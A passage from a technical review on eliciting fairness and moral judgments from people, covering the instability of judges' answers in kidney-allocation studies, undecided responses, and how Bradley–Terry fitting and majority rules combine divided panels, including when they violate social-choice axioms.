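Current models still judge some sentences differently even when the only change is the group named. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four language models on 421 sentence templates, each filled in with seven different groups. All four had a balanced accuracy above 95 per cent on the wider set of test cases. Yet changing only the group changed the verdict on up to 10.5 per cent of the hateful templates, depending on the model. Two of the models missed hateful statements about women more often (by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points)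 than the same statements about other groups. Their explanations often described such a statement as personal dislike when it was about women, but as an attack on a group when it was about anyone else. Adding a written definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic did not close the gap.

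## How stable one judge's answers are

Every method so far treats a judge's answers as evidence of a standard she already has. Metric elicitation allows errors only when she compares nearly equal classifiers, Ilvento's procedure requires that she doesn't change her mind, and the Bradley–Terry model adds random errors to fixed scores. In the fairness studies, judges mostly answered each question once, so the results can't show whether a judge would have given the same answer a week later. The best evidence on this comes from a different moral choice, which of two patients should get a kidney when both need one.

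### The same question for two weeks

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, questioned online participants in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session contained 60 pairs of fictional patients, six of which appeared in every session. The researchers expected three of these six pairs to be easy and three to divide people. They analysed only participants who gave at least 300 answers, which left 19 in the first study and 52 in the second.

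In one controversial pair from the second study, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependant and had waited five years. The second would gain 20 years, had no dependants and had waited three years. The two also differed in weight and in how much they could work after the transplant. Participants chose the first patient 53 per cent of the time.

Response stability is how often a judge gives the same answer when the same question is repeated. Boerstler and colleagues measured it as the share of repeats in which a participant picked whichever of the two patients they chose more often. Someone who picks one patient eight times out of ten is 80 per cent stable. The lowest possible figure is 50 per cent, but someone who answered twenty repeats by tossing a coin would average about 59 per cent, because the measure counts whichever patient came up more.

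In the second study, stability was above 99 per cent on two of the easy pairs and 99.0 per cent on the third. On the controversial pairs it was between 85.8 and 87.9 per cent. If her answers are independent, a judge who gives her usual answer 86 per cent of the time will contradict herself about 24 per cent of the time when asked the same question twice. Only five of the 52 participants never changed an answer on any of the six pairs. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, a larger follow-up, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) analysed 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, these people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair.

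Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this. In Boerstler and colleagues' second study, participants took longer over answers that went against their usual choice. For the pair described above, these answers took 13.7 seconds on average, against 9.1 for the usual one. Participants also had to confirm each choice in a window, and they went back in fewer than 2 per cent of trials, so they rarely saw a choice as a slip. The number of differences between the patients wasn't decisive either, since one of the easy pairs differed on all five features.

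Some of the instability may come from the display. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and swapped the patients between left and right so that participants wouldn't recognise a repeated pair. A judge who tends to favour the patient on the left would therefore look unstable even if nothing about her changed over the two weeks. Position can strongly affect choices when people have little else to go on. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts a classic experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one, though none of them mentioned position as a reason.

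### Whether errors gather on close calls

The Bradley–Terry model predicts more reversals when a judge values two options almost equally. To test this, Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave each feature, then used those weights to compute a priority score for every patient. On the controversial pairs, participants were more stable when the two patients' scores were further apart (a correlation of 0.43). Keswani and colleagues found a similar link when they estimated the weights only from pairs that weren't repeated, so the unstable answers can't have produced it.

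This supports the Bradley–Terry model over the assumption in metric elicitation that a judge never gets a clear case wrong. Even on the easy pairs, participants changed from their usual answer in up to 1 per cent of repeats. At that rate, about 18 per cent of twenty-question searches would contain at least one wrong answer, and a binary search can't recover from an early one. But closeness explains only about a fifth of the variation in stability, given the correlation of 0.43.

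Close calls are also the cases that learning methods select. A binary search moves towards options the judge can barely tell apart, and Dorner and colleagues' program chose the sentence pairs it was least sure about. The judge's answers to these questions are the most informative about where she draws the line, but she is also the most likely to reverse them. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) reports simulations in which choosing questions this way beat choosing them at random only when the noise was small. When preferences were very unstable, it could do worse than random choice.

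Wu tested how much such errors affect reward models. When the labels were reversed on the 30 per cent of pairs with the smallest gaps in score, the models learned almost nothing. Reversing the 30 per cent with the largest gaps did much less damage. A judge who guesses on close pairs would reverse only about half of them, so the test is harsher than ordinary indecision.

### Models of one person on different days

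The six repeated pairs cover very few of the choices a specification would have to determine. Boerstler and colleagues therefore fitted a separate model to each participant's answers in each session. They then used the models to predict a choice for every possible pair of patients (5.76 million pairs in the second study) and counted how often two models' predictions matched.

| Models compared | First study | Second study |
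|---|---|---|
| Different sessions of one participant | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Different participants | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| Different sessions of a simulated consistent judge | 88.3% | 88.6% |

The simulated judge in the second study always chose the patient who had waited longer. If both had waited equally long, it chose the one with more elderly dependants, and so on down a fixed list. It never made a mistake, but the models learned from its answers still disagreed with each other on about 11 per cent of pairs, because one session's answers aren't enough to determine the rule. For real participants, the figure was about 20 per cent.

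The gap doesn't establish that participants change how they decide between sessions, though Boerstler and colleagues take it as evidence that they do. A judge with fixed weights who sometimes makes mistakes on close calls would make them on different pairs each day, so the models fitted to her answers would differ too. A better comparison would be a simulated judge who keeps the same weights but makes mistakes as often as real people do. If the models fitted to the simulated judge's answers also agreed about 80 per cent of the time, noise alone could account for the gap.

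A participant appears to agree with herself only about 6 percentage points more than with a stranger, but the gap would probably be wider if both comparisons had used equal amounts of data. The models of different people used all of each person's sessions, up to 600 answers, while the models of a single session used about 60, and more answers make models steadier.

### Noise, drift or no standard

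One way to separate random error from real change in a judge's standard is to compare her answers across shorter and longer gaps in time. If her standard is fixed and her errors are random, her Monday answers should match Tuesday's about as well as the following Monday's. Keswani and colleagues found that agreement between the models fell as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was only −0.12. Standards therefore drifted somewhat, but this drift accounts for little of the disagreement.

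The researchers also divided participants by whether their answers and their fitted models were more or less stable than the median. The 147 people who were stable on both counts tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on, perhaps because they were getting tired or working out what mattered to them. The 153 who were unstable on both counts used many features throughout and kept changing the weight they gave to each. Models trained separately on each person's answers were wrong 16 percentage points more often for this group than for the stable one. In three of four tests, they also made more errors for the unstable group the further the new questions were from the training questions.

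When a judge's answers change, the right response depends on why. If she has thought harder and changed her mind, the specification should follow her later answers, but if she was tired, her earlier answers are better evidence. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which happened from choices alone and also need to ask for reasons.

The reasons people give for their choices can also be unreliable. Wu asked 50 online workers to choose the better of two chatbot responses and then explain the choice. In a fifth of the trials, the page showed them the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They failed to report the switch in 91 per cent of these 200 trials. One worker chose an answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer for details that the chosen one lacked. Wu argues that people construct such preferences while answering,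 under the influence of wording and context. If so, averaging repeated answers won't remove that influence, because it pushes every answer the same way.

The experiment is weaker evidence about moral standards, because people may fail to notice a switch when they have forgotten two unfamiliar pieces of text, and some of the workers' explanations still matched the response they had originally chosen. People probably also care more about who gets a kidney than about which response they chose. Stability of 99 per cent on the easy pairs is hard to explain if participants had no standard at all. The results on the hard pairs fit the possibility that some people have a standard and apply it imperfectly, some revise it, and some may not have one that settles the case.

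A judge can also have a firm standard that the question doesn't let her apply. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, show that some views concern a whole set of decisions and can't be broken down into answers about single cases. Suppose a judge wants two food deliveries split evenly between two charities. If a researcher asks her only where the first delivery should go, her answer depends on where she imagines the second will go. She could answer differently on two days without changing her mind, and repeating the question would never reveal that she wants an even split.

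A more direct test would be to show a judge her own conflicting answers and ask which she stands by. If she calls one a mistake and still does a week later, she probably has a standard. If she defends both, the researcher should stop treating either as an error. None of the kidney studies described here ran this test.

### Judges who would rather not choose

A judge who changes her answer may not have wanted to choose either option. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) asked two groups 15 questions about which of two patients should get a kidney. The 60 people in one group had to choose a patient, while the 62 in the other could also say "flip a coin". The second group chose the coin flip in 275 of its 930 answers, about 30 per cent.

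Many people who chose the coin seem to have leaned towards one patient but didn't think the difference should decide who got the kidney. In the group forced to choose, the more popular patient in each pair got 83 per cent of the votes on average. In the group that could choose the coin, that figure is 77 per cent if the coin answers are split evenly, as if the patients were tied, and 89 per cent if they are left out. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about seven in ten of the people who chose the coin would have picked the more popular patient when forced.

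McElfresh and colleagues asked participants to choose between two patients who were identical except that one had three alcoholic drinks a week and the other had four. When participants had to pick one, they overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker, but when they were allowed to flip a coin, most preferred to do that. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the forced answers would find a large difference between the patients, because it infers a strong preference from consistent choices. High response stability therefore doesn't show that a judge would endorse the resulting rule. This matters for individual fairness because a judge might want two such similar patients treated alike.

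In a second experiment, the researchers compared several models of when people choose to flip a coin, using data from 106 participants who had chosen that option at least once. For 29 of them, the best model was that people flip a coin when the patients' scores are close. For 22, it was that people flip a coin when both patients have a strong claim. A neural network fitted 30 people best, but it predicted poorly for many of the others and did not explain people's choices. Treating every undecided answer as a near-tie would therefore misinterpret many judges' answers.

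Flanigan and Si distinguish indifference, when nothing important favours either option, from conflict, when strong reasons favour both. They found signs of indecision, such as hesitation or going back and forth, in 18 of 20 earlier interviews about kidney choices. Two of the three pairs in every interview came from Boerstler and colleagues' unstable cases, so the figure describes how people handle hard choices rather than how often they face them.

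They also simulated forcing undecided judges to answer. When the judges chose at random, the learned rule lost 0.5 per cent of the value it could have achieved on an average decision and 21 per cent in the worst case. When the judges favoured the candidate most like themselves, the rule lost 2.6 per cent on average and 39 per cent in the worst case. A developer who checked only average performance could easily miss the effect of this favouritism.

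### Rules that a weighted sum cannot express

A formula can misrepresent even a perfectly stable judge if it doesn't match how she thinks. The interviews that Flanigan and Si reused come from *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), which describes several ways of deciding that a weighted sum would miss. Some participants cared whether a patient had any dependants but not how many. Two suggested that age should count only against patients who were much older than the others. A weighted sum gives a patient with three dependants three times the credit of a patient with one. That is wrong for a judge who cares only whether a patient has any, and asking her the same questions again won't correct it.

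Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, propose a model with two steps. It first converts each feature of a patient into points, using a separate curve for each feature. It then adds up the points and compares the totals. In the version closest to Bradley–Terry,

P(x preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(h(x) − h(y))), where h(x) = h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + …

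Here x₁ might be the number of dependants and h₁ the curve that converts it into points. If every curve is a straight line, the model is the usual weighted sum. If h₁ jumps at one dependant and then stays flat, the model represents the judge who cares only whether a patient has any dependants. One feature can also change the curve for another. When the researchers fitted the model to one participant in Boerstler and colleagues' first study, they found that extra years of life mattered to this person only if the patient had no dependants.

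The more realistic model hardly improved the predictions. It was right about 90 per cent of the time in both of Boerstler and colleagues' studies, compared with 90 and 89 per cent for logistic regression, a standard method based on a weighted sum. When simulated judges followed the kind of rules the model assumes, it was right 89 per cent of the time and logistic regression 85 per cent. The gain may be smaller for real judges because they sometimes change their answer to the same question, and no model can reliably predict those answers.

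Accuracy is a poor guide to which model is the better specification, because two models can be right equally often and still disagree about every patient with three dependants. A judge could look at the curves and say whether they describe her view, although Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't yet tested this with users. The same idea could help with similarity metrics, since converting the features first would let a Mahalanobis distance treat the step from no dependants to one differently from the step from one to two.

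### What reduces the problem

Repeating a question and taking the majority answer makes the result more stable, but requires more questions. If a judge gives her usual answer 86 per cent of the time and her errors are independent, the majority of three answers will match it about 95 per cent of the time. Repetition helps little when a judge is close to evenly split, and if she is exactly evenly split, a majority vote only makes her look as if she has decided. Researchers also need to change the order of the options between repeats, or a preference for one side of the screen will look like a stable judgment.

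Letting judges say they are undecided may help more. In one of Flanigan and Si's simulations, a method that used these answers brought the total error in the weights below 0.05, out of a maximum of 2, after about 25 questions. With forced choices, the error was 0.16 after 100 questions, even though the simulated judge resolved her indecision exactly as the method assumed. Discarding the undecided answers gave a larger error of 0.34. Asking judges whether they felt indifferent or conflicted added almost no benefit, so a single "can't decide" button would be enough. However, the simulations assume that people report indecision accurately, and real judges might press the button to save effort.

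Other technical remedies depend on knowing why a judge's answers vary. Keswani and colleagues discuss methods that give more weight to her latest answers, which suit a judge who has changed her mind, and methods designed to tolerate random errors, which suit a judge whose views have stayed the same. If her answers varied because she was getting tired, the first kind of method would give the most weight to her worst answers.

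Judges can also review their answers. Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *(De)Noise*, asked 643 people to estimate apartment prices and then reconsider them. Some reviewed their estimates one at a time, while others saw pairs of apartments that they had ranked differently from most people. Reviewing these pairs made the final estimates more accurate and brought different people's estimates closer together. Telling participants why they were seeing those pairs made no significant difference. The experiment didn't measure whether each person became more stable over time. Apartment estimates can be checked against listing prices, but moral judgments have no equivalent check. Showing a judge the pairs on which she disagrees with most people could make her look more consistent by moving her towards the majority. It would be safer to choose pairs on which she had contradicted herself.

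## How far judges disagree and what combining their answers does

Judges whose own standards never change can still disagree with each other. The students in Jung and colleagues' study varied widely in the constraints they set, and the former jurors made very different bail decisions about defendants they rated equally risky. A court or a lender needs one specification, so someone has to combine the answers. Two reasonable ways of combining the same answers can produce opposite rules.

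### Agreement on similarity and on tolerance

Shah asked about fairness more directly than the juror study did. Ten judges compared 500 pairs of African-American COMPAS defendants and 500 pairs of white ones. The cards listed each defendant's age, sex, charge and criminal history. They left out race, but a heading named the population. Judges said whether a risk assessment system should treat the two defendants similarly, meaning that significantly different risk scores would be unfair.

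Shah measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

P is how often two judges give the same answer about the same pair, averaged over all judges and pairs. Pₑ is how often they would agree if everyone answered at random but the overall shares of yes and no stayed the same. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.549 for one population and 0.512 for the other. If yes and no were equally common, two judges picked at random would agree on about 77 per cent of pairs in the first population and 76 per cent in the second, compared with 50 per cent if they tossed coins. Most pairs would then have a clear majority answer.

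Shah fitted a Mahalanobis distance to the majority answers for each population, scaled so that a pair at distance 1 was equally likely to count as similar or not. A second study measured how large a gap in risk scores people would accept between defendants within distance 1 of each other. Thirty Black and thirty white judges each judged 200 pairs, with both defendants' risk scores shown, for a total of 12,000 judgments. From each judge's answers, Shah estimated the gap that judge would accept half the time.

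| Panel | Median gap accepted half the time | Median under a stricter rule | Middle half of judges, stricter rule | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black judges | 0.039 | 0.035 | 0.020 to 0.100 | 0.40 |
| White judges | 0.063 | 0.060 | 0.035 to 0.178 | 0.43 |

The stricter measure is the largest gap below which a judge accepted at least 90 per cent of what she saw. By either measure, most of these judges would reject the tolerance of 0.3 that Jung and colleagues used for some of their reported results.

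The medians suggest that the Black panel was stricter, but the study doesn't establish a difference. The interval for the difference under the stricter rule, −0.035 to 0.075, includes zero, and the p-values range from 0.05 to 0.14. Each panel also judged defendants of its own race, so even a clear difference might have come from the cases instead of the judges. Limits varied much more within each panel than between the panels. A quarter of the white judges had a limit of 0.035 or less, and another quarter had a limit of 0.178 or more.

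The instructions may have added to this variation. They told judges that an earlier phase had confirmed that the two defendants were similar, when the pairs had come from the fitted distance. A judge who thought two defendants were different could say so only by accepting a larger gap.

### Disagreement about what to measure

People also disagree about how to score the fairness of a whole classifier. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025), in *EARN Fairness*, explained eight fairness metrics to 18 people with no background in AI, using a model that rates people's credit. Each person then ranked their three favourites. Three metrics got nearly all the first places:

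- Conditional statistical parity (seven people): groups get good ratings equally often once people are matched on something relevant, such as employment.
- Counterfactual fairness (six people): changing only someone's age, gender or status as a foreign worker doesn't change their rating.
- Consistency (five people): similar people get similar ratings.

Two people couldn't choose between the last two groups, so they counted in both. Nobody put plain statistical parity first, although it's the metric researchers use most. The gap people would accept between groups ranged from 0 to 30 percentage points.

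A larger survey shows how an average could hide views like these. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* asked 837 crowdworkers to choose twenty times between two hypothetical hiring models, which differed in their predictions for two of ten applicants. It estimated how much weight each person gave to seven metrics and grouped people with similar weights. The two largest groups, with 377 and 368 people, had no particular leaning on the three fairness metrics. They differed over whether a model should above all screen out unsuitable applicants or be right about the ones it recommends.

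The other 92 people did have views on fairness, but they conflicted. A cluster of 41 wanted qualified Black and white applicants to have equal chances and gave little weight to equal overall rates of selection. A cluster of 22 had the opposite priorities. In an average over all 837 people, these groups would partly cancel each other out, and the majority would outweigh what remained. The small clusters are uncertain because twenty choices are few for estimating seven weights, and the clustering method will divide any data into groups.

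### A majority with no consistent order

Settling such disagreements by majority vote can produce contradictory answers even when each judge's own answers are consistent. Suppose three judges rank defendants x, y and z by their similarity to a fourth defendant, a.

| Judge | What she cares about most | Order, from most to least similar to a |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | The charge | x, y, z |
| Beth | Age | y, z, x |
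| Carol | Past convictions | z, x, y |

Anna and Carol say that x is closer to a than y is. Anna and Beth say that y is closer than z. Beth and Carol say that z is closer than x. Each verdict has a two-to-one majority, but no distance function can satisfy all three, because x would have to be closer to a than x itself is.

A researcher might never notice that the majority's preferences form a cycle, because Ilvento's procedure sorts people by asking only some of the possible questions, and she assumes that judges agree. Suppose majorities put x before y, y before z, and z before x. If the researcher first compares x with y and then compares z only with y, the answers give the list x, y, z. Starting with y and z and then comparing x only with z gives y, z, x. Both lists look like the panel's considered view, but each depends on the order of the questions. Jung and colleagues' constraints would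 still allow a solution if majorities formed a similar cycle, since equal scores satisfy all of them.

### What one Bradley–Terry score does to a divided panel

Fitting a Bradley–Terry model always produces an order, so it hides such cycles. The model also treats a split vote as if one judge were unsure, when the split may come from two groups who are each certain. For the second case, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the fitted scores rank the options by their Borda count, a voting rule, if judges compare all pairs equally often and each option can have any score. An option's Borda count is the share of judges who prefer it to another option, averaged over all the other options.

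Suppose 100 judges compare three lending models. Sixty prefer A to B and B to C. The other forty prefer B to C and C to A.

| Model | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | −0.31 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.55 |

A majority of judges prefers A to each alternative, but B gets the highest score. The fitted model gives a 42 per cent chance that a judge prefers A to B, although 60 per cent of judges do. More data wouldn't correct this, because the error comes from describing two groups with one set of scores.

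There is a case for B, since nobody ranks it last, while forty judges rank A last. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable options over divisive ones. Critics reply that this rewards blandness. A developer who fits a Bradley–Terry model has chosen the Borda count, perhaps without knowing it.

The rule also makes the order of two options depend on what else is on the list. If the researcher drops C, which every judge ranks below B, then A beats B by 60 to 40 and gets the higher score. Halpern and colleagues point out that this matters for language models, which can produce many near-copies of one answer. Adding copies can change the scores of other answers even though nobody's preferences have changed. One remedy is to give each near-copy less weight, but the researcher then again needs a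 similarity metric to measure the distance between answers.

Judges can also exploit the rule. If the sixty who favour A pretend to like B least, B's Borda count falls to 40 per cent, C's rises to 50, and A wins with 60. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that people who label data for language models have the same incentive to misreport.

### Numbers of people and strength of feeling

A comparison records which option someone prefers but not how much the choice matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money.

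Suppose 80 per cent of users each lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about the grant, and the other 20 per cent, who are low-income students, each gain 20. The average user gains 3.2 units, but the vote is four to one against mentioning the grant. The Bradley–Terry model turns that vote into a score difference of about 1.4 in favour of leaving the grant out. The difference would be the same if each low-income student gained 2 units or 2,000.

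Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of options by average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are. The two orders do match when disagreement adds the same kind of random variation to every option, but that condition fails here because the grant affects one group far more than the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues also caution against simply giving more weight to strong feelings, since catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

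### Two minimum requirements and how fitting breaks them

Social choice theory, the study of how groups combine preferences, tests voting rules against basic requirements called axioms. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, apply two of them to reward models:

- **Pareto optimality.** If every judge prefers a to b, the result must rank a above b.
- **Pairwise majority consistency.** If some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the model can represent it, the result must be that ranking.

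The lending example violates the second axiom, because the majority's views form the consistent ranking A, B, C but the fitted scores put B first. Pareto optimality is harder to violate. When every option can have its own score, the Borda result guarantees it, because an option that everyone prefers to another also has the higher Borda count.

Ge and colleagues show that the guarantee no longer holds when the score is a weighted sum of features, which a model needs in some form to score options that no judge has seen. They prove that the standard ways of fitting such a sum, including Bradley–Terry, can violate both axioms. Even when every judge prefers one option to another, the fitted model can rank them the other way round.

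Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain how this happens with an example that needs only one judge. Suppose she values one feature at 0.2 per unit and another at 1 per unit. She compares three options:

| Option | First feature | Second feature | Judge's own score | Score with fitted weights near (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | about 1 |
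| b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.008 | about −0.01 |

She prefers c to b, but the fitted weights rank b above c. The example limits the overall size of the weights, so a larger weight on one feature leaves less for the other. Weight on the first feature separates a clearly from both b and c, which improves the fit a lot. Weight on the second mainly separates b from c, which are so close that ordering them correctly hardly improves the fit. With several judges, no explicit limit is necessary, because large weights worsen the fit where the judges disagree, and this restricts the weights in the same way.

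Hollender and Kraiczy prove that Pareto optimality can still fail with more flexible models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and simple neural networks of any fixed width. They also show that it holds for weighted sums, under further assumptions, when the comparisons cover all directions evenly and the two options are the same distance apart in every pair. Even then, majority consistency can fail. This suggests that researchers should choose their pairs with the fitting in mind, although real cases are seldom so evenly arranged.

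These results show what can happen but don't measure how often it does. Hollender and Kraiczy, like Halpern and colleagues, acknowledge that large panels rarely agree unanimously. But the mechanism is also relevant to similarity metrics, because a squared Mahalanobis distance is a weighted sum too, with the entries of the matrix as its weights. This is a concrete reason to take seriously Ilvento's warning that a learned distance could contradict a comparison on which every judge agreed.

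### Choosing how to combine the answers

If three of ten judges say that a model must treat two defendants alike, a majority rule imposes no such requirement. This rule is easiest to justify when judges share a standard and sometimes misapply it, because their separate mistakes tend to cancel out. Dorner and colleagues used majority votes to label their test pairs, and Shah used them to fit distances, counting a five-to-five tie as "not similar". But a six-to-four vote then has the same effect as a unanimous one, and if the same three judges are outvoted on every pair of a certain kind, the specification leaves out their view of those pairs.

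Using majority labels also doesn't guarantee that both axioms hold. If developers reduce each comparison to the majority's answer before fitting a Bradley–Terry model, and each option's score can vary freely, the model ranks options by how many majority contests they win. In the lending example this puts A first. But Ge and colleagues prove that when scores are weighted sums, any rule that uses only majority verdicts can violate Pareto optimality. They designed a more complicated rule that satisfies both axioms, but developers would have to replace the usual fitting procedure to use it.

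At the other extreme, one judge could be enough to impose a constraint. Like Ilvento's lower bounds on distance, this rule errs on the strict side. A model that meets every constraint satisfies every judge, but the judges' mistakes add up instead of cancelling out. If each of ten judges wrongly demands equal treatment for 5 per cent of the pairs that need no constraint, and their mistakes are independent, about 40 per cent of those pairs will get one.

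Meeting several standards at once can also require much larger changes to a model's scores than meeting any one of them. In an example from Shah, a model gives four people scores of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. One standard allows a gap of at most 1/6 between the two lowest scores and between the two highest, and another sets the same limit for the two middle scores. Either standard can be met without moving any score by more than 1/12. Meeting both limits the four scores to a range of 1/2, so at least one score has to move by 1/4 or more, three times as far. With n people, the combined standards can require up to n − 1 times as much movement as the most demanding single standard.

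Jung and colleagues take a middle course and weight each constraint by the share of judges who support it, so the three judges' demand counts for 0.3. The weights show how divided the panel was and give a minority some influence. But violating a minority's constraints also uses the least of the program's violation budget. If one judge in ten cares about a kind of case that the others overlook, the program can gain accuracy by concentrating its violations there. The weights reflect how many judges hold a view, not how strongly they hold it, so they wouldn't help the students who need the grant either.

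Shah's framework instead allows each community its own distance and tolerance, so other communities can't outvote one with a distinctive view of similarity. But it doesn't limit how differently a model can treat people from different communities. As Shah notes, a model could give everyone in one community a score of 0 and everyone in another a score of 1 without violating either community's standard. Someone also has to define the communities, and demographic groups may not match differences of opinion. Shah found more variation within panels than between them, and in the job-matching survey neither gender nor political affiliation was clearly linked to any cluster.

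Another option, used by Siththaranjan and colleagues, is to train a model to predict a range of scores for each case. The range is wide where judges disagree for reasons the data don't record. They tested the model on comparisons of chatbot responses, half made by people looking for helpfulness and half by people looking for harmlessness, with no record of which was which. The responses themselves could explain 0.53 of the variation in scores, compared with 0.89 for the helpfulness data alone and 0.77 for the harmlessness data alone, a sign that the combined data lacked information that affected the judgements.

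They then judged each response by the low end of its range. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, one version of the model preferred the harmful response 13 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for an ordinary reward model. That version was 2 percentage points less accurate on helpfulness. The strongest argument for this approach is that developers can see a disagreement before they settle it. They still have to decide how to settle it, and using the low end of the range is close to using the strictest judge's score.

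Halpern and colleagues describe methods that choose at random among competing options, or train several reward models and sample from them, instead of resolving the disagreement between judges. That may suit a chatbot, where variety is often welcome. But in lending, random choice could hold two similar applicants to different standards, which individual fairness is meant to prevent.

### Letting judges negotiate

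All these methods treat the answers as fixed, but judges can also try to persuade each other. Luo and colleagues divided their participants into three teams of six, putting people with similar preferences on different teams, and asked each team to make a choice that every member approved. One person didn't attend, so 17 took part.

One team voted to eliminate options until it was split three to three between conditional statistical parity and counterfactual fairness. It agreed to apply conditional statistical parity first and to use counterfactual fairness when someone complained. In the second team, everyone defended their favourites and nobody changed their mind. They refused to accept a majority vote and finally adopted conditional statistical parity followed by both counterfactual fairness and consistency. The third team held a debate, which two people dominated. It chose the same two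 metrics as the first team but put counterfactual fairness first.

Unlike a formula, negotiation lets people approve the result itself and not only the answers that went into it. People also learn from one another: one participant realised only in the group discussion how hard it would be to explain which people count as similar under the consistency metric. But 17 people produced three different agreements, so the outcome depended on who took part and how they talked. Each team also reached agreement by combining metrics, which leaves open what to do when a model can't satisfy all of them. Sessions like these are practical for choosing a metric or a tolerance, but a panel couldn't debate thousands of pairs.

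### Who gets asked

Any method of combining answers gives weight only to the people who were asked. In the college example, a panel drawn mainly from low-income families would reverse the chatbot's ranking, even if no one changed their answer.

Crowdworkers are cheap and plentiful, so several can judge each pair, but they can be a poor match for the people a system affects. In the job-matching survey, 89 per cent of the participants were white, 67 per cent were men and all had jobs. About 95 per cent had experience of developing a machine-learning model, which is not typical of job seekers. The researchers had already excluded 263 of the 1,100 respondents, most of them for failing attention checks.

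Experts know things that a short record leaves out, such as what a particular charge usually involves, and Ilvento requires her judge to know the field. But experts can still disagree. Luo and colleagues cite earlier research on loans in which data scientists preferred group fairness while lending specialists focused on individuals. Experts also tend to choose from the metrics they already use, which weren't the ones participants in *EARN Fairness* preferred.

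The people affected have the strongest claim to be asked, since they live with the decisions. In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) let 18 of them build their own fairness criteria for credit rating instead of only choosing from a list. Participants first said in their own words what fairness meant to them, then saw explanations of standard metrics, and then built their criteria with an interactive tool and a researcher's help. Sessions averaged about 95 minutes. Some of the criteria concerned the procedure rather than the outcome. For example, the tool could express a rule that gender must not contribute to the decision. Comparing two people's scores can't capture such a rule, because a model could use gender and still give both the same score.

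This study used "affected" broadly. Its 18 participants were members of the public with no training in AI, and five had no experience of loans. People who have been refused credit might have set different criteria. Those with a direct stake may also favour people like themselves. In the job-matching survey, 56 per cent of the cluster that wanted models to reward expertise were experienced programmers (23 of 41), compared with 35 per cent of all participants, and the researchers suggest this kind of favouritism as an explanation. They recommend a diverse panel, which brings in more of the competing interests but doesn't determine how much each should count.

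## How many judgments are needed

A diverse panel is practical only if each member can answer their share of the questions. The total number of questions can range from twenty to millions, depending mainly on how many parameters the answers must determine and how often judges contradict themselves.

Most published results give a rate of growth rather than a count. For example, "order N log N" means that the number of questions rises in proportion to N log N, but it leaves out the constant factor, which could be 2 or 200. The results below assume that judges keep the same standard while they answer.

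### A handful of weights

The doctor's trade-off between missed cancers and false alarms is a single angle between 0 and 90 degrees. Hiranandani and colleagues use four questions each time they halve this range. Five halvings, or 20 questions, narrow it to less than 3 degrees, and two more narrow it to less than 0.02 radians, about 1 degree. The number of questions therefore grows only with the logarithm of the precision.

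They also prove that no method can improve on this rate. A yes-or-no answer can at best rule out half of the remaining possibilities, and 90 degrees contains 30 intervals of 3 degrees, so any method needs at least five answers. Extra questions stop helping once the remaining classifiers are so similar that the judge may answer wrongly, because a wrong answer makes the method keep the wrong half.

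Finding k weights instead of one angle takes on the order of k log(1/ε) questions, where ε is the precision. If the formula also has squares and products, the method of Hiranandani and colleagues needs order k² log(1/ε) questions, because the number of weights grows with k². Five classes give 20 weights, five ordinary ones and 15 on squares and products. A nearly matching lower bound shows that no search method could use far fewer questions unless the formula is simpler. If the judge cares about squares but not products, the count drops to roughly order k. Including fairness between groups raises the count again, because the procedure runs once for each pair of groups, or ten times for five groups.

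### Sorting people by distance

Ilvento's procedure places every person in the sample on a list, so the number of judgments it needs grows with the size of the sample. Sorting N people by their distance from one representative takes order N log N triplet queries, or roughly 10,000 for 1,000 people. At ten seconds each, these would take about 28 hours, though judges who agree could divide them up. The procedure also asks numerical questions, and their number is of order 1/α or log N, whichever is larger, where α is the permitted rounding error. For 1,000 people and α = 0.1, both are about 10. Without the triplet queries, the judge would have to give all 999 distances as numbers.

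Ten thousand looks small next to the 499,500 pairs that 1,000 people form, but it covers only one representative. Ilvento's formula for a random set of representatives is

(1/b) ln(1/(bδ)),

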